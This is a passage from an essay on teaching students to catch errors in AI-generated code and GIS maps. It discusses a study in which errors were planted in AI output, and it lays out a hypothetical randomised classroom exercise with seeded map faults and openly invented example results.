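A new prompt counted as solving the problem if it produced a correct program, even if the system then planted another error in it. Planted errors were easier to fix partly because they appeared only after the AI had produced a correct program, so the prompt was already adequate. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't attribute the difference to planting errors. They suggest that students practise different skills on the two kinds, revising their prompts after the AI's own errors and reviewing code after planted ones.

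Students described the exercise as useful practice in reading and debugging code, and some said it had made them more careful. But they knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so the study measured whether they could repair a known error. Only about 7 per cent of the AI's responses were correct, so students were nearly always right to be suspicious. The study also had no comparison group without planted errors.

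The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trembinski's students could recognise bad geography when asked to in an exam, and the Auckland students were already taking a programming course. In both cases the teachers used errors to make students apply knowledge they already had, so neither case shows that errors can teach that knowledge. The argument for teaching fundamentals also doesn't require keeping AI out of a whole degree. A teacher could spend one session on drawing and measuring buffers and the next on faulty AI-generated ones, before moving on to joins.

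Teaching the fundamentals before the errors seems the most sensible order on present evidence, because a warning about a weakness helps most when the learner can do the check it calls for. A teacher could test this by randomly assigning students to two groups with the same material and hours, one starting with the errors and the other with the fundamentals, and comparing their results on a later test.

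### Building a seeded-error exercise for maps

The hypothetical exercise below combines Auckland's method of planting errors with features of experiments from other fields. Suppose a teacher has 60 planning students who can already buffer, join and reproject layers. She randomly assigns 30 to the exercise, and the other 30 spend the same time on ordinary GIS work.

1. She writes a correct program for calculating park access and runs it on 20 towns. A colleague recalculates a few districts with other software. Mezősi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in geography, warn that the AI itself cannot be given the job of validating its results, and the AI-written reference solutions in GISAgentBench did contain errors.
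2. She makes faulty versions of four kinds, with one error in each. The program buffers in Web Mercator, loses one district and doubles another in a join, counts overlapping buffers twice, or uses a park file without the parks from the last ten years.
3. She keeps a faulty version only if the map opens normally, every share lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and at least one district moves to the other side of the council's target. These conditions do the job of Auckland's rule that a faulty program must run but fail a test.
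4. Each student in the exercise receives eight towns, four with errors and four without. Half of these students practise on unit and join errors, the other half on overlaps and old data. Every town appears in its correct version for some students and in a faulty version for others, so that a town that merely looks odd doesn't distort the results. The students get the map, table, program, layers and metadata but aren't told how many towns are wrong.
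5. For each town, students decide whether the map is ready for a council paper. If they send it back, they name the fault and a district where it shows. They also write down each check and the value they found.
6. When everyone has decided, the teacher reveals the errors. The class runs the check that exposes each one, on a correct map as well as the faulty one.
7. A month later, all 60 students judge the remaining 12 towns. Four contain one error each, one of every kind, and eight are correct. The instructions ask which maps are ready for the council and don't mention errors.

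Each kind of error is familiar to half of the students who did the exercise and new to the other half. If the students catch more of the familiar errors, this can't be because those errors were easier to spot. The table gives invented results for the comparison group and three possible results for the students who did the exercise.

| | Practised errors sent back | Other errors sent back | Correct maps sent back |
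|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | – | 40% | 10% |
| Exercise taught particular errors | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Exercise also improved checking in general | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Exercise only raised suspicion | 70% | 70% | 35% |

A test without correct maps would make the last result look like the best, and one with only practised errors could not tell the three results apart. Students in the Berlin experiments became alert only to the kind of failure they had met, so mapping students may also learn to spot only the particular errors they practised.

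The teacher should also score whether students name the right fault, since a student may reject a bad map for the wrong reason. The written checks help explain why students miss errors. A student who never compared the park file with a recent photograph needs a better routine, while one who compared them but misread the photograph needs more practice with photographs.

A class of this size would give only a rough answer. The 30 students in the exercise would make 60 decisions about errors of a kind they had not practised, so a catch rate of 60 per cent would have a standard error of at least 6 percentage points. With nine students, as in the Map Doctor course, the standard error would be at least 12 points. Small departments could use the same towns and combine their results.
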